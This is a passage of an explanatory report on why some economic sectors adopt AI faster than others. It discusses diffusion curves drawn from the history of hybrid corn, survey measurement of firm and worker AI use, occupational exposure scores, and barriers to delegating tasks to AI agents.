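# Why some sectors adopt AI faster than others

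## The ideas needed to compare sectors

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to write, answer questions and produce working code. ChatGPT brought them to the general public at the end of 2022, and sectors have since adopted them at very different speeds. Software developers, customer-support desks and marketing departments began using them within months, while courts, government offices, heavy industry and doctors making medical decisions moved more slowly. Social scientists have studied such differences since the 1940s, and their best-known case is the adoption of seed corn.

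AI adoption differs between industries. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) grades large listed American companies from 1 to 5 on how far they have adopted AI. More than half of the software and services firms received a 4 or a 5, while a quarter of the firms in food, beverages and tobacco mentioned no AI activity in 2025. Adoption also differs between functions within firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey of American businesses, in which those using AI most often applied it to sales and marketing, and least often to distribution, production and sourcing.

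Hospitals are harder to classify. Health care businesses used AI slightly more than American businesses overall in early autumn 2026 (27.6% against 24.6%), according to the Census figures tracked in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Yet the hospital technology chiefs interviewed that October for *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) named uses of AI that they still refuse. Whether health care is adopting AI quickly or slowly depends on what we count as adoption and how we measure it.

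In December 2026, many language models work as *agents*, meaning that they use tools and take many steps towards a goal by themselves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and grades each task by how long it takes a person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, above all in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

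### Capability, adoption and use

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or an organisation to use a technology in its work, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a sector or a population over time. Capability can be far ahead of adoption and diffusion, partly because someone first has to turn the model into a usable product. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separate the invention of new methods (the language model itself) from the development of products that people can use, and both of these from diffusion. A hospital, for example, buys a program that uses a language model and fits its record system, if somebody has built one.

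A model that does well in tests can also perform badly once it is in a product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, which used an older kind of predictive model rather than a language model, looked accurate in the company's own validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model had partly learned to detect sepsis from the fact that a doctor was treating it.

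*Intensity of use* is how much of their work adopters do with AI. People disagree about whether AI is spreading quickly largely because some count adopters and others count hours. The number of adopters has grown very fast. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, puts the share of US employees who use AI at work at 40%, up from 20% two years before, and notes that the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They add that comparisons with the personal computer favor AI, since a PC was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. Their figures are old, but the gap between adoption and hours of use had not closed by early 2026. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026),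 Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that over two thirds of the top executives used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Two organisations that use AI with the same intensity may use it in different ways. In *augmentation*, a person does the task with AI help. For example, a lawyer asks for a list of counterarguments and then writes the brief. In *delegation*, an AI system does the task, and a person assigns it and may check the result. A sector can therefore adopt AI early but be late to delegate tasks to it. Augmentation is much more common so far. Two thirds of the AI-using firms that Bonney and colleagues surveyed reported augmentation as the only effect of AI on their workers' tasks.

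### The S-curve and hybrid corn

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t₀)))

Here P(t) is the share of users at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The slope b sets how steeply the curve rises, and t₀ is the date when it reaches half its ceiling. The speed of growth at any moment is b × P × (1 − P/K), so it depends on both the share that has already adopted and how far that share is below the ceiling.

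Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, made this curve a tool for comparison. Hybrid corn comes from crossing specially inbred lines, and it yielded some 15 to 20% more than the older varieties. Iowa farmers went from planting it on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Farmers in Alabama had barely started by then. Zvi Griliches, an economist at Chicago, fitted a logistic curve to the acreage figures of 31 states and so reduced each state's history to a start date, a slope and a ceiling. A logistic curve has no true beginning, so for the start he took the date at which a state reached 10% of its ceiling, which falls 2.2/b years before t₀. Four of his states show how differently the numbers can combine:

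| State | Start | Slope b | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling | Ceiling K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4 | 100% |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 11 | 95% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8 | 80% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 9 | 65% |

The other states were all slow compared with Iowa, but in different ways. Georgia started late. New York was gradual. It started only three years after Iowa and reached nearly the same level, but took almost three times as long to get there. Adoption in North Dakota seemed to be capped.

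Griliches then looked for separate causes and traced the start dates to the suppliers. He called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to develop suitable seed for each region. Seed companies went first where they expected the most profit. In the Corn Belt a salesman could call on every farmer, but the South's small, scattered corn fields made that far too expensive. Good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s, and Griliches remarks that it makes no sense to blame southern farmers for being slow to accept seed that did not exist. Nor does it make sense to blame a sector for being slow to adopt AI if nobody has yet built a decent AI product for it.

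The slope and the ceiling of the curve depended more on the buyers. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that farmers switched faster where the gain in bushels per acre was larger and where farms had more acres. In areas with low and erratic yields, such as the western edge of the Corn Belt, the expensive seed did not pay on the poorer land, and the curve flattened early.

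Griliches measured acreage rather than counting farmers, and almost no farmer planted a whole farm with hybrids on the first try, so his P combines adoption with intensity of use. Most AI surveys instead count firms that use AI at all, so their adoption curves can approach the ceiling while AI still does very little of the work.

### Late, gradual or capped

Suppose that 20% of the firms in each of two sectors use AI today, that both adoption curves have a slope of 0.5, and that the ceiling is 90% in the first sector and 25% in the second. A survey taken today would show the same adoption rate in both. But the first sector has reached less than a quarter of its ceiling and is gaining nearly 8 percentage points a year, while the second has reached four fifths of its ceiling and is gaining 2. In five years, adoption will be about 70% in the first sector and 24.5% in the second. The sector with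 the lower ceiling started about five years earlier.

The ceiling can't be estimated from the first few years of data. While P is far below K, the formula is close to K × exp(b(t − t₀)), which is plain exponential growth, and a higher ceiling combined with a later midpoint gives the same curve. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that AI use in health care more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. If the sector was still near the bottom of its curve, this implies a slope of roughly 0.55, but the ceiling could be 30% or 95%.

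People can misjudge the ceiling on adoption even late in the process, as Griliches did with hybrid corn. He estimated the ceiling, K, by eye, trying values on special graph paper until the points fell on a straight line. Dixon re-examined his estimates with more recent data in *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980), and found that adoption had continued past them. Meyers and Rhode, in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, summarise the result as adoption reaching nearly 100% almost everywhere. The 65% ceiling Griliches estimated for North Dakota had been only a temporary limit. He had warned in 1960 that better hybrids would raise the ceiling.

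For AI this is a serious problem, since the product improves every few months. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve with a fixed ceiling will underestimate eventual adoption. It instead adds together three curves, for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous systems, each starting before the previous one levels off. The general idea seems right, but three curves require estimating nine parameters instead of three, and the historical evidence comes from electricity and computing. It is safer to treat any ceiling for AI as conditional on the models and products available at the time.

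A more basic complaint is that the logistic curve describes diffusion without explaining it. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, points out that the 1957 paper gives no reason why farmers did not all switch at once. Edwin Mansfield later offered one by assuming that news of an innovation spreads like an infection. If users and non-users meet at random, the number of new users is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the share who have already adopted, and the logistic curve follows. David himself preferred to assume that everyone is fully informed but that adoption becomes profitable at different times for different users, for instance because a fixed cost is worth bearing only on a large farm. David's version looks more useful for AI, since hospital managers have almost certainly heard of ChatGPT. Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*,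 admitted to not being "entirely happy" with a curve driven only by time, and had tried a version driven by better seed and falling prices. In 1957 he called his curves a "summary device", and they work well enough for that purpose.

### Sector, function and task

A *sector* is a branch of the economy, such as health care. Each sector contains *functions*, such as billing or marketing, and each function consists of *tasks*, such as drafting a letter to an insurer. A hospital sends bills, writes notes about patients and performs surgery, and it may adopt AI faster for some of these than for others. In the Census survey, 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three functions or fewer.

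If a survey counts a firm as a user once it has AI in any function, a sector's adoption rate depends on the function where AI is easiest to adopt. A clinic that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements raises the figure for health care as much as one that uses AI to read scans. A firm's answer also doesn't show whether its staff use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* documents workers using AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and workers not using it in their tasks at firms that have.

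The mix of tasks within a sector also affects the shape of its adoption curve. Griliches noted that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic itself, and that the approximation holds only when the parts develop in similar ways. Corn districts within a state did, but billing and surgery probably will not. Adoption in a sector made of such unlike parts could level off for years, then rise again when AI reaches another function. Comparing tasks within the same workplace is therefore often more informative than comparing industries.

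### Four explanations, and takeoff

There are four competing explanations for why some sectors adopt AI faster than others. The first is that the leading sectors are those whose work the models do well. The second is that people hand work to AI where an undetected mistake does little harm and where they can easily check the result. The third is that adoption depends on the law, through licences, which reserve some work for qualified people, and *liability*, the duty to pay for harm that a decision or product causes. The fourth is that *incumbents*, the firms and professions already established in a market, would have to reorganise their workflows and data before they benefited from AI. More than one of these may be true, and they may affect different parts of the adoption curve. A missing product delays the start of adoption, whereas a rule that a doctor must make the decision would limit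 how far delegation could go but might not affect augmentation.

The choice between them would matter most if AI began to improve much faster than it does now. A *takeoff* is a period in which AI capability rises very fast, possibly because AI speeds up AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the dispute over how fast AI would then spread. Those who expect rapid diffusion point to the record speed at which people signed up for ChatGPT, and think highly capable systems would spread in a way that today's adoption does not reflect. Their opponents answer that sign-ups are the wrong measure, and that regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure will hold adoption back however capable the models become. The two sides disagree about whether a jump in capability would by itself raise the curve's b and K, or whether institutions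 would continue to set them.

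## How AI use by sector is measured

Estimates of the share of firms that used AI in 2026 range from about 25% to nearly 90%. Some come from surveys of firms, in which an owner or manager answers for the whole business. Others come from surveys of workers, who report their own use. Researchers can also count payments to AI companies or conversations on an AI platform.

Business surveys can miss AI use because a manager may not know that staff paste documents into a free chatbot. Payment records show that somebody bought a subscription, but not whether anybody used it. Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed both businesses and workers in the early summer of 2026. It found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, while 55% of working people used it for work or education.

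### The Census survey

The main source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The Bureau splits them into six panels and sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every twelve weeks for a year.

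Only about one business in ten replies to the Bureau's survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* still has some 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added extra questions on AI, so chance errors in the national figures are small. But a large sample doesn't correct for differences between businesses that reply and those that don't. If 20% of those that reply use AI and only 10% of the rest do, the survey estimate will be 20% when the true rate is 11%.

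Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". When it changed this phrase to "in any of its business functions", the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Almost all of the increase came from firms reporting AI they already used in marketing, administration and finance.

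The change in the question didn't affect all sectors equally. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, puts the jump at 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. This implies that the measured rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from under 5% to 12% in manufacturing. The rate in professional services therefore went from nearly five times the rate in manufacturing to less than three times. A consultancy that uses AI to write a report is using it to produce its service, so it could already answer yes to the old question, but a factory that used AI only to write brochures had to answer no and can now answer yes.

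Changing the wording broke the ‌series. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes no official defence of the old wording, but mentions a Census economist who opposed the new wording because it meant starting again and losing track of growth since 2023.

The Census Bureau reworded its question again within a year. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI" and reminded them that this used to be called AI. An executive order required the new name. The question's examples also changed and now include marketing, coding and customer service, which might prompt more people to answer yes. So far the national figure shows little sign of an effect. It was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

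### Firms or employees

The Census Bureau can weight its answers in two ways. Let uᵢ be 1 if firm i uses AI and 0 if it does not, let nᵢ be its number of employees, and let N be the number of firms:

firm-weighted rate = Σuᵢ / N

employment-weighted rate = Σnᵢuᵢ / Σnᵢ

For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 18% by the first formula and 32% by the second. The 32% is the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI, and many of them may never use it themselves.

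The share of firms that use AI is lower than the share of employment in those firms because big firms are few, employ most people and use AI more. In Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms and 56% of employment. Willison's chart of Census data puts their AI use at 40.7%, averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50 employees. Combining Allen's size distribution with these rates implies that about 23% of firms use AI and that they account for about 34% of employment.

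AI use doesn't always rise with firm size. Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more (23.3%) than those with five to nine (21.1%). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller firms.

### Sectors and functions

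The same Census article gives the Bureau's most recent comparison of sectors, for the two weeks ending 3 May 2026. The rate of AI use was 39.7% in information (which includes software, publishing and telecommunications), 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail, and 19.8% across all businesses. Professional services and education were also near the top in the national results from the winter, and construction, transportation and agriculture were near the bottom, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

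Allen compares Census figures from the end of 2025 with the November 2025 Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers whether they use generative AI for their job. The manufacturing row is derived from the changes Allen reports.

| Sector | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
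| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |
| All | 18% | 41% |

The order of sectors is almost the same in both columns, which is good evidence that the ranking is real. Manufacturing is an exception, because the share of its firms using AI is well below the national average while the share of its workers using AI is close to average. Manufacturers employ many engineers, accountants and salespeople, and a large manufacturer with thousands of AI users counts as one firm. Whether manufacturing is a slow adopter therefore depends on whether we measure firms or workers.

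The Census supplement also asked which functions firms use AI in. Among adopters, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing are the least common. Only 18% of firms had adopted AI, so roughly 9% of all American firms used it for sales and marketing. Among firms whose staff use generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information and 47% for analysing documents.

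Published figures don't show that AI use varies more by function than by sector. The St. Louis Fed's figures for European firms that use AI range from 35% in marketing and sales to 21% in production, a factor of less than two. Information firms in the table are more than four times as likely to use AI as hotels and restaurants. The comparison is not quite fair, because the European figures leave out firms that don't use AI, and those firms lower a sector's rate. Function and sector also overlap. Production in a law firm or a software company consists of writing, so part of the apparent difference between sectors is a difference between kinds of work.

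### Health care is not behind

Health care and social assistance has had a higher rate of AI use than US businesses overall in every Census survey since November 2025, according to tabulations by the consultancy Kent Applied. In the survey ending 4 October 2026, the rates were 27.6% and 24.6%. These results contrast with the usual account, in which health care adopts AI slowly.

However, health care's small lead over the average has nearly gone. In the two surveys since the "Super Intelligence" wording was introduced, health care was at 24.6% against an average of 24.2%, then 25.3% against 25.0%. The narrowing can't safely be attributed to the new wording, because the average lead had already fallen from 2.9 points in the winter to 1.8 in the summer. The health care figure also often changes by about three points between surveys, since a different panel answers each time. The safest reading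 is that health care businesses adopt AI at about the average rate, or slightly above it.

The figure for health care is a limited measure of AI use in hospitals, because a hospital with 5,000 employees counts once, the same as a dentist with five. The sector also includes child care, as well as nursing homes and other residential facilities, which use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Drug companies, which Allen thinks are probably heavy users, count as manufacturing.

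### Why other surveys find more

Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses in Britain between January and April 2026 for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). They found that 32% used AI, double the 16% of the year before, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. Information and communication led with 61%, followed by real estate with 45%, ahead of finance and business services (39% each). Real estate is also above average in the American data, though accounts of early adopters rarely mention it. The British figure is probably a little low, because interviewers in the first wave asked for the person in charge of technology, and DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* acknowledges that this misses AI that staff use unofficially.

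Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and got a much higher figure, with 69% of firms using AI. Their American data come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey with 1,032 responses to the AI questions. In that survey, firms that use AI accounted for 78% of employment, while the Census Bureau was finding at the time that 18% of firms used AI.

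Allen compares the two surveys and thinks the biggest reason for the gap is probably who is in the sample and what the surveyors count. More than a quarter of the Atlanta respondents were at firms with at least 250 employees, against about 2% of the Census respondents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, published a month after Allen's note, gives the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. The difference in firm size surely matters, but this suggests that it matters less than Allen supposed.

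Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the question is worded. The Atlanta survey listed seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and older machine learning, and counted a firm as an adopter if it used any of them. The figure drops to 54% for language models alone. People also remember technologies from a list that they would otherwise forget. The St. Louis Fed suspects this happens in the main European survey, which lists eight. It calculates that 34% of American firms would have been using AI in early 2025 if the ratio of production use to any use were the same in America as in Europe. That is twice the share the Census Bureau measured that November with its single general question. Allen adds that executives may feel some pressure to report that they use AI.

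The consulting firm McKinsey has the highest figure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them work for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars. Large organisations are therefore heavily overrepresented, and the sample includes only people willing to answer a McKinsey questionnaire about AI, so the results don't represent firms in general.

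Ramp, a company that handles other businesses' spending, uses payment records instead of a survey. Each month it calculates the share of more than 85,000 American businesses that paid for an AI product, which was 55.9% in September 2026. This avoids the faulty memories and boasting that can distort survey answers, but it misses free tools and anything bought outside Ramp, so the true rate among Ramp's customers could well be higher. Those customers also chose a modern spending platform, and there is no reason to expect an average building contractor to behave like them.

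The Census survey is the best of these for comparing sectors, despite its low response rate, because its sample covers nearly the whole economy and every respondent gets the same question. Its estimates of how much each sector uses AI are much less certain than its ranking of the sectors.

### What a yes leaves out

A firm that answers yes to a survey question about AI use may have one employee who asks a chatbot for slogans, or it may have rebuilt its customer service around AI. Its answer stays the same if it moves from the first to the second, so a yes/no series can flatten while AI does more of the work. The series can also rise quickly while each adopter's use grows little. In Britain, the share of businesses using AI nearly tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, from 12% to 35%, but the ONS found that the average adopter went from using 1.4 AI technologies to only 1.6. Just 10% of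 adopters with ten or more employees said they use AI extensively. In the British government survey, 14% of businesses considered AI tools of high or critical importance to their operations.

Surveys of workers do better here because they can measure how often people use AI. In Allen's figures, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found in March 2026 that about a quarter of those under 50 who use AI at work had used it daily. Many adopters' low use may help explain why, despite 69% adoption, about nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect of AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

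### Records from a single platform

The AI companies' own records show what people actually do with AI, task by task, on a scale no survey can match. But they cover only the people who use that company's product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure the distortion with a simple ratio:

ψ = (an occupation's share of the platform's conversations) / (its share of employment)

ψ is an occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment, so it would be 1 for every occupation if a platform's users mirrored the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude, so their ψ is about 9. Among Claude's enterprise customers, they account for 52%, and their ψ is about 15. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations, so their ψ is 0.08.

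Yin and Ogut then tested whether this affects conclusions about jobs. They estimated how employment changed after 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, using a published score that combines a rating of what AI can do in each occupation with that occupation's share of Claude conversations. When they repeated the analysis with ten sets of conversations, changing nothing else, the size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. When they replaced Claude's consumer records with its enterprise records, the estimated effect changed sign. Reweighting occupations to match their share of the workforce shrank the estimate by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. Measures built on Claude conversations, such as observed exposure, have the same problem. OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise cover only the firms that bought it.

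The adjustment can also remove too much. Programmers may be overrepresented on Claude because they prefer it to other products, which is a bias, or because they use AI far more than cooks do, which is what a study of adoption is meant to measure. Researchers can't separate these explanations using one platform's records. The worker survey gives a rough check. By ψ, computer occupations are over a hundred times as present on Claude as food preparation workers, whereas in the survey, workers in the information sector are only 3.3 times as likely to use generative AI as those in hotels and restaurants. The two numbers need not agree, because occupations are not sectors and heavy users produce many conversations each. Still, a gap that wide is a good reason not to rank sectors using one company's logs.

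## The view that adoption follows what models can do, and forecasts based on it

Firms in information, professional services and finance use AI the most, while hotels, restaurants and builders use it the least. The simplest explanation is that language models are good at much of the work in the first group, such as drafting contracts and repairing programs, but can do little in the second, where much of the work is physical, like carrying plates or laying bricks. If this is the main reason, the gaps will close as models improve, without any change in law or management.

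Programming is the best example of adoption following capability. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Programmers are now among the heaviest users of AI. Supporters of the capability view expect accountants, engineers and doctors to follow once models improve as much at their work.

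### How an exposure score works

Testing this view requires a measure of what models can do in each occupation, whether or not anyone there uses them. The standard one comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task counts 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if somebody would first have to build software around the model, and 0 otherwise. Human raters and GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately. An occupation's exposure score, β, is the average over its tasks:

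β = (share of tasks that need only the model) + 0.5 × (share of tasks that also need software)

An allergist's job, for example, can be shortened to five tasks. The label for prescribing is a worked example in the raters' instructions, and the labels for the other four tasks come from applying those instructions.

| Task | What would halve the time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write up the patient's history | The model alone | 1 |
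| Prescribe medication | The model plus software | 0.5 |
| Interpret test results | The model plus software | 0.5 |
| Examine the patient | Nothing | 0 |
| Explain the diagnosis in person | Nothing | 0 |

The average is 2/5, so the allergist's exposure is 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues sometimes give double weight to the tasks that O*NET calls core. If every task except writing up the history is core, the score drops to 3/9, or 0.33.

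Prescribing gets 0.5 even though, under the instructions, a person must still make the final decision. A high score therefore means that a worker could do the task faster, not necessarily that the worker could hand it over. Eloundou and colleagues report that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble separating feasibility from other considerations on tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgment, and on tasks such as meetings, where several people would have to change their habits.

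The value of 0.5 is a convention, and the scores depend heavily on it. The allergist would score 0.2 if tasks that need extra software counted 0, and 0.6 if they counted 1. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) repeated this calculation for the whole American workforce. They found 5.5 million people in occupations that score above 0.5 when these tasks count 0, 36.2 million when they count 0.5 and 74.1 million when they count 1. No data can settle which value is right, because it depends on how much to count software that nobody has built yet.

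In the human ratings, survey researchers, writers and interpreters had the highest β, all above 0.8. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and tyre repairers, had no exposed tasks. By industry, data processing and hospitals scored high, and manufacturing, agriculture and mining scored low. Industries rank in a similar order in the Census adoption figures, except that health care has only an average adoption rate despite hospitals' high exposure.

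### Evidence that use follows exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic compared the 2023 ratings with what people later did with Claude, and found that 97% of the tasks they observed had a score of 1 or 0.5. Only 55% of all tasks on the list have those scores, by Mouchel and colleagues' count of GPT-4's labels, so the size of the two categories doesn't explain the result. Tasks with a score of 1 make up 13.5% of the list and 68% of Claude's use, while tasks with a score of 0 make up 45% of the list and 3% of the use. The average task in the first group gets about 75 times as much use as the average task in the second. The ratings came before most of this use, so they can't simply be a description of it.

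Surveys of workers show the same pattern and don't depend on one company's customers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) is based on interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, with most interviews conducted in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, 1.5% of workers used generative AI at work, compared with almost 25% in the most exposed fifth.

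Exposed occupations also employ more graduates and more people who work at a computer all day, so some of this difference may have other causes. Henseke finds that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure goes with 10.1 percentage points more use before adjusting for such factors, and 4.9 points more after adjusting for education, computer use, workplace size, industry and a few other things. The smaller figure probably understates the effect of capability, since working at a computer is part of what makes a job suitable for a language model. But the link between exposure and use is also stronger among graduates and among employees who have a say in how their workplace is run, so two people with equally exposed jobs are not equally likely to use AI.

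*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in mid-2025 and found more use in occupations with higher exposure, measured with a different kind of score. Users in the more exposed occupations also saved more time. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time with AI, while a few tasks, mainly physical coordination and dealing with complaints, took longer. This pattern of time savings supports the capability view better than adoption rates do, because fashion or an employer's encouragement could lead people to try a tool but would not make it save them time. The savings were small, though. Users worked 3.8% fewer hours on average, and about half saved almost no time.

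Comparisons between countries give similar evidence. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) built the Agent Delegability Index, which rates how much of each task an AI agent could take over. Across 101 countries, the share of work that agents could take over correlates at 0.86 with Claude use per working-age person (1 would be a perfect correlation). They had expected middle-income countries to use AI less than their mix of jobs would allow, but found no such shortfall. However, rich countries have more office jobs and more money for subscriptions, so income could explain much of this correlation. In their data, national income alone accounts for 71% of the variation in the index.

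### Feasible tasks without AI

Much of this evidence contrasts office work with manual work. Exposure scores are much worse at distinguishing one kind of office work from another. Mouchel and colleagues tested the 2023 score on pairs of tasks, one that people use Claude for and one that they don't, and checked how often it ranked the first higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The score is right 77% of the time when the pairs come from all tasks, but only 54% when it rates both tasks as feasible. Of the 1,863 feasible tasks in the test, about one in seven showed significant use. So the score identifies work that people can't use AI for, but is little help in predicting which of the remaining tasks they will use it for.

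A supporter of the capability view could argue that the 2023 score measures capability poorly. It has only three values, and its instructions describe a model that can take in no more than 2,000 words and knows nothing about the past year. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, with instructions written for the AI agents of 2026, the figure rose from 54% to between 64% and 67%. In the version that they also fitted to Claude's usage records, scores fell from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters and from 0.48 to 0.05 for paediatricians, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Anthropic also reported in January 2026 that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, which a yes-or-no measure of feasibility would miss. A better measure of capability evidently explains more of the pattern of use, but still leaves most of it unexplained.

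The gap between what models can do and what they are used for is large even where models are most capable. Massenkoff and McCrory measure *observed exposure*, which counts a task only if it is feasible for a model and shows up often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude does automatically get full weight, and tasks that people do with its help get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Observed exposure is 75% for computer programmers, 67% for data-entry workers and zero for 30% of all workers. In computing and mathematics as a whole, 94% of tasks are feasible, but observed exposure is 33%.

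The definition of observed exposure explains part of this gap. If everyone in computing used Claude for every feasible task, but only as an aid, observed exposure would be just 47%. Claude is also only one of several AI products. Even so, if capability were the main limit, the gap should have nearly closed in computing, where models are strongest and workers know the most about them.

Factors other than a model's ability can limit adoption, as the authorisation of drug refills shows. Eloundou and colleagues gave this task a full score of 1, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they found no sign of anyone using Claude for it. Some doctors may use other software. Still, models can already write a short message to a pharmacy, so a better model is unlikely to change how often doctors use AI for this task. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that legal constraints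 and the need for specific software and human checking hold back the use of AI for tasks like this one.

People who use AI also think it could do more of their work than it does now. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) began in April, respondents estimated that AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed exposure of their occupation. This is some evidence that the feasibility ratings aren't just too generous, although people who answer an AI company's survey may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

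### Four barriers to delegation

Exposure measures how much AI could help with tasks, so a sector could be highly exposed even if none of its tasks could be handed over to AI. The Agent Delegability Index was meant to capture this difference. For each of 18,796 tasks, two Claude models judged whether the AI agents available in October 2026 could do nothing useful, assist a person, carry out substantial parts, or complete the whole task. They had to consider only what was technically possible, not what employers want or what the law allows. By their ratings, tasks that agents could at least partly take over account for 35% of the world's working time, weighted by employment, but tasks that agents could complete without a person contributing or correcting anything account for only 2.5%.

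The index ranks occupations in nearly the same order as exposure does, with a correlation of 0.93. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean the index adds little. But its correlation with actual use of Claude is only 0.69. Squaring these correlations shows that the index accounts for 86% of the variation in exposure and 48% of the variation in use. Errors in the usage data must explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

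The two models also noted what stands in the way of full delegation, choosing from four barriers. A task can face more than one.

- *Physical*: somebody has to be present or handle something.
- *Accountability*: a law, a licence or liability requires a person to do the task or sign for it.
- *Trust*: the task depends on care or persuasion in person.
- *Access*: the task requires systems, data or places that an agent normally can't reach.

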